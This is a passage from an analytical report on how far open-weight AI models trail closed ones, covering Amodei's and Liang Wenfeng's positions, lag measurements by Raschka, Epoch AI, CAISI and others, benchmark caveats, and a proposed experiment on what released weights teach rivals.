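Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a post on 27 July (Anthropic, 2026). He denied that the company had ever wanted a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, and he considers it "irrelevant" to that fear whether the government's models have open weights. His second fear is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He thinks open weights may be riskier in this respect because developers cannot monitor or withdraw them.

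Amodei proposed export controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. In support of the first two, he argues that China cannot build stronger models than America's without American chips, and that distillation lets Chinese companies get more from the chips they have. He thinks distillation can bring them within a few months of the American frontier but not past it. He does not discuss whether rivals can learn training methods from weights or technical reports.

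If a model's outputs are as valuable for distillation as he believes, releasing a leading model's weights would give every competitor an unlimited supply, a consequence he does not discuss. This hardly affects his case about China, since the leading American models are closed. But it means companies in America and elsewhere could train their own models on K3's outputs.

### Liang Wenfeng on know-how

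In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, argued that keeping a technology closed gives only a temporary advantage when the field is changing quickly. In his view, a firm's lasting advantage is its team, which accumulates know-how as it works. By that reasoning, DeepSeek could publish its models and papers without giving away what mattered most.

Liang's argument depends on tacit know-how mattering more than anything a rival can read or download. DeepSeek's history supports only part of that argument. Moonshot built Kimi K2 on V3's published architecture and had a stronger model within seven months, so DeepSeek's know-how did not keep it ahead of a competitor that had studied its report. But DeepSeek kept inventing, and Zhipu's GLM-5 and Moonshot's K3.1 Pro both use its later sparse attention. Publication seems to have reduced DeepSeek's lead without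 harming its ability to produce new ideas.

Moonshot's launch post does not explain why the company releases its weights. Scientific American suggests it does so because other organisations can then host K3 on their own processors when Moonshot has too few. If that was the reason, Moonshot wanted its model to spread, and whether rivals would learn from it was secondary.

### How Raschka and Epoch AI measure the lag

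If weights and reports taught rivals most of what they need, one would expect developers to catch up quickly after a release. Several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses the simplest method. He takes the score s of an open-weight model on one index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high:

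lag = d_open − min{d : F(d) ≥ s}

Here d_open is the day the weights became public, and F(d) is the best score of any closed model released by day d. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights.

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
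| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 175 days |

After release, the lag grows by one day every day until a better open model appears. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro was therefore 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The common statement that the best open-weight model trails by three months and the best American one by six comes from these figures. Moonshot had offered K3.1 Pro as a paid service since 23 October, and counting from that date instead of the release of the weights would shorten its lag at release from 64 days to 52.

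Epoch AI (2026), a research group, accounts for uncertainty in the scores on its index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. It resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated both models' scores for each sample. If the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch AI counted it as having plausibly caught up. The average lag was four months, compared with three from January 2023 to October 2025.

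This test favors open models. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. Their margins of error overlap widely, so K2.6 could count as level with a model that is probably a little better. When Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. The data do not include K3.

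### Public and private benchmarks

Another analysis, covering 17 benchmarks, measures the time between a closed model first crossing a score threshold and an open model crossing the same threshold. The thresholds are usually set every five percentage points. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several of them on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 crossed the same ones on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months, which is the same interval as Raschka's 130 days for R1.

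The researchers then separated the nine benchmarks with public questions from the eight with private ones. The open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Developers may have trained on some of the public questions, as Alibaba apparently did with Qwen2.5. If open developers do this more than closed ones, the public benchmarks understate their lag in general ability, and the private results are a better guide to how well they have learned to build a successor.

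The private results have two problems of their own, both of which would exaggerate the lag. To keep the questions secret, evaluators often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose software can make a model perform slightly worse. Closed developers have also received some "private" questions, because testing a model through its owner's service sends the questions to the owner. Different benchmarks also measure different skills, and the three reasoning benchmarks, which had the largest lag as a group, were all private.

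### Two months behind or eight

DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, illustrates how much the choice of test matters.

| Measurement | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's general index | 2.2 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, cyber tests | About 7 months |
| US testing centre CAISI, combined score | About 8 months |

*How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, gives the first figure and matches the model with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the British institute's finding, based on 70 narrow tests of cyber skills, that recent open models resembled closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was at the short end of that range. V4 Pro was at the long end and fell between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026) gives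 the third figure.

CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, rates models on a scale where each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If a model solves half of a set of tasks, its odds are 1 to 1, so a model rated 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 and solves 91%. In its preliminary evaluation of K3, CAISI based the cyber rating on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so that rating is much less certain than those of other models.

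Mozilla instead used data from METR, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they would take a person. Mozilla estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and that open models are about 4.4 months behind. The best closed model could therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open model can (2^(4.4/5.5)).

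The measurements conflict on whether the lag is growing. On the Artificial Analysis index, it peaked near ten months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and has since shrunk to between two and three and a half months. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the lag was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Estimates of the lag for DeepSeek-V3 also differ by more than two months between studies. yaroslavvb matches it with Claude 3 Opus, which is 9.8 months older, while SemiAnalysis scores it almost level with GPT-4o, which was then seven months old.

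These figures probably understate the gap with the most advanced developers, because they count only released models. Epoch AI and Raschka both point out that closed companies may be using stronger models privately. This matters less when comparing two open-weight models on the same index.

### Catching up with models that nobody released

Rivals never had the weights of the closed models in these comparisons. Moonshot came within about three months of the frontier, on Raschka's measure, by following Anthropic and OpenAI, neither of which had released the weights of its leading model. A developer therefore doesn't need a leader's weights to come close, though it may need other things that leaders provide, such as proof that a method works or outputs to train on. The lags measure how quickly companies follow one another by all means combined, so a short lag is poor evidence that open weights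 teach much.

K3 allows a more direct comparison, because from 27 July every developer had its weights, its report and some of its training software. Moonshot then showed how much those weights could still be improved. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that K3.1 Pro is a further post-trained version of K3, with especially large gains in tasks that need repeated coding, tool use and debugging. Moonshot launched it 88 days after releasing K3, and by December no other open-weight developer had matched it.

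Other companies could also start from K3, but they lacked Moonshot's training tasks, its data, its nine teachers and the staff who had already trained K3. This fits the view that weights alone are not enough to produce the next model. It is better evidence than a comparison of two companies' separate models, because Moonshot and its rivals had nearly the same starting point. However, Moonshot had K3 before anyone else and could begin work on K3.1 Pro whenever it liked, perhaps from a checkpoint it never published. It is also unclear whether any well-funded rival tried to improve K3. If few did, the absence of a better version is weak evidence of how hard that is.

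Amazon's Ergo scored higher than K3 on the index Raschka used, despite its longer lag of six months. Closed models had first reached K3's score on 23 April and Ergo's on 9 June. Ergo's lag is longer because closed models had improved further by the time Amazon released it. An American company had thus passed K3 a little over four months after K3's weights appeared.

Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights and K3 has 2.8 trillion, so Ergo isn't K3 with further training. Amazon could have learned from Moonshot's report, used K3 to write training data, or done neither. Preparing the data and pretraining a model of Ergo's size takes months, so Amazon may have settled the main design before July.

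### What else could explain the differences

The gap between the best open-weight model and the best American one depends heavily on companies' release strategies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had models close to or stronger than K3.1 Pro but kept their best ones closed. If any of them had released the weights of its leading model, the American lag would have fallen to zero immediately, without anyone learning anything. Raschka's six-month figure therefore reflects what American companies are willing to publish and can't be used to measure what their engineers know.

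Computing power differs just as much. According to genaiassembling, K3 has 104.2 billion active weights, so each training token takes about 3.2 times as much computation as it did for K2. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked processors just to run K3 for users. Many groups with access to the report could not afford to test its main ideas at full size. Companies also rarely publish how much they spent on a particular model, so outsiders can't tell how much spending contributed to its scores.

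Time since release matters because developers work in cycles of many months. Four months was enough for Moonshot to post-train K3 again, but a company that decided in August to copy K3's architecture might still be pretraining in December. A comparison in mid-2027 would better show how much the weights and the report helped rivals, but by then newer releases will also have influenced their models.

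Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may pull ahead by training continually on feedback from their own users. Releasing a model's weights can't pass this advantage on to rivals. A company whose customers download its model and run it privately also sees much less of how they use it.

Rivals may also make progress by training on the outputs of closed models. TechRadar (2026) describes the accusation that Moonshot distilled Claude Fable 5 to build K3. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, only five weeks before K3's launch, which is enough time to affect post-training but hardly the pretraining of a model with 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot could have used earlier closed models for longer. If it did, K3's short lag partly reflects access to Anthropic's or OpenAI's services, and a rival that avoided such outputs would look slower for reasons unrelated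 to K3's weights.

### A cleaner comparison

To isolate the effect of weights, researchers would need several teams with similar experience, the same computing budget and the same access to closed models. One group of teams would receive a new model's technical report, a second would receive the report and the weights, and a third would receive neither. Each team would train a successor from scratch, and evaluators would score the results on private tests after a fixed time. The difference between the first two groups would estimate what the weights add to the report. A fourth group could continue training from the released weights, which would show how much of the benefit comes from skipping pretraining.

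Such an experiment would be too expensive at K3's size but possible at a smaller one. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the final run of Olmo 3's larger model cost $2.75 million. At that price, five teams in each of the first three groups would need about $41 million of computing time, before salaries and failed trials. The teams would also have to log which files they opened and which decisions each file changed. Without these logs, a better score would show that the weights had helped, but not whether anyone had learned from them how to train a model.
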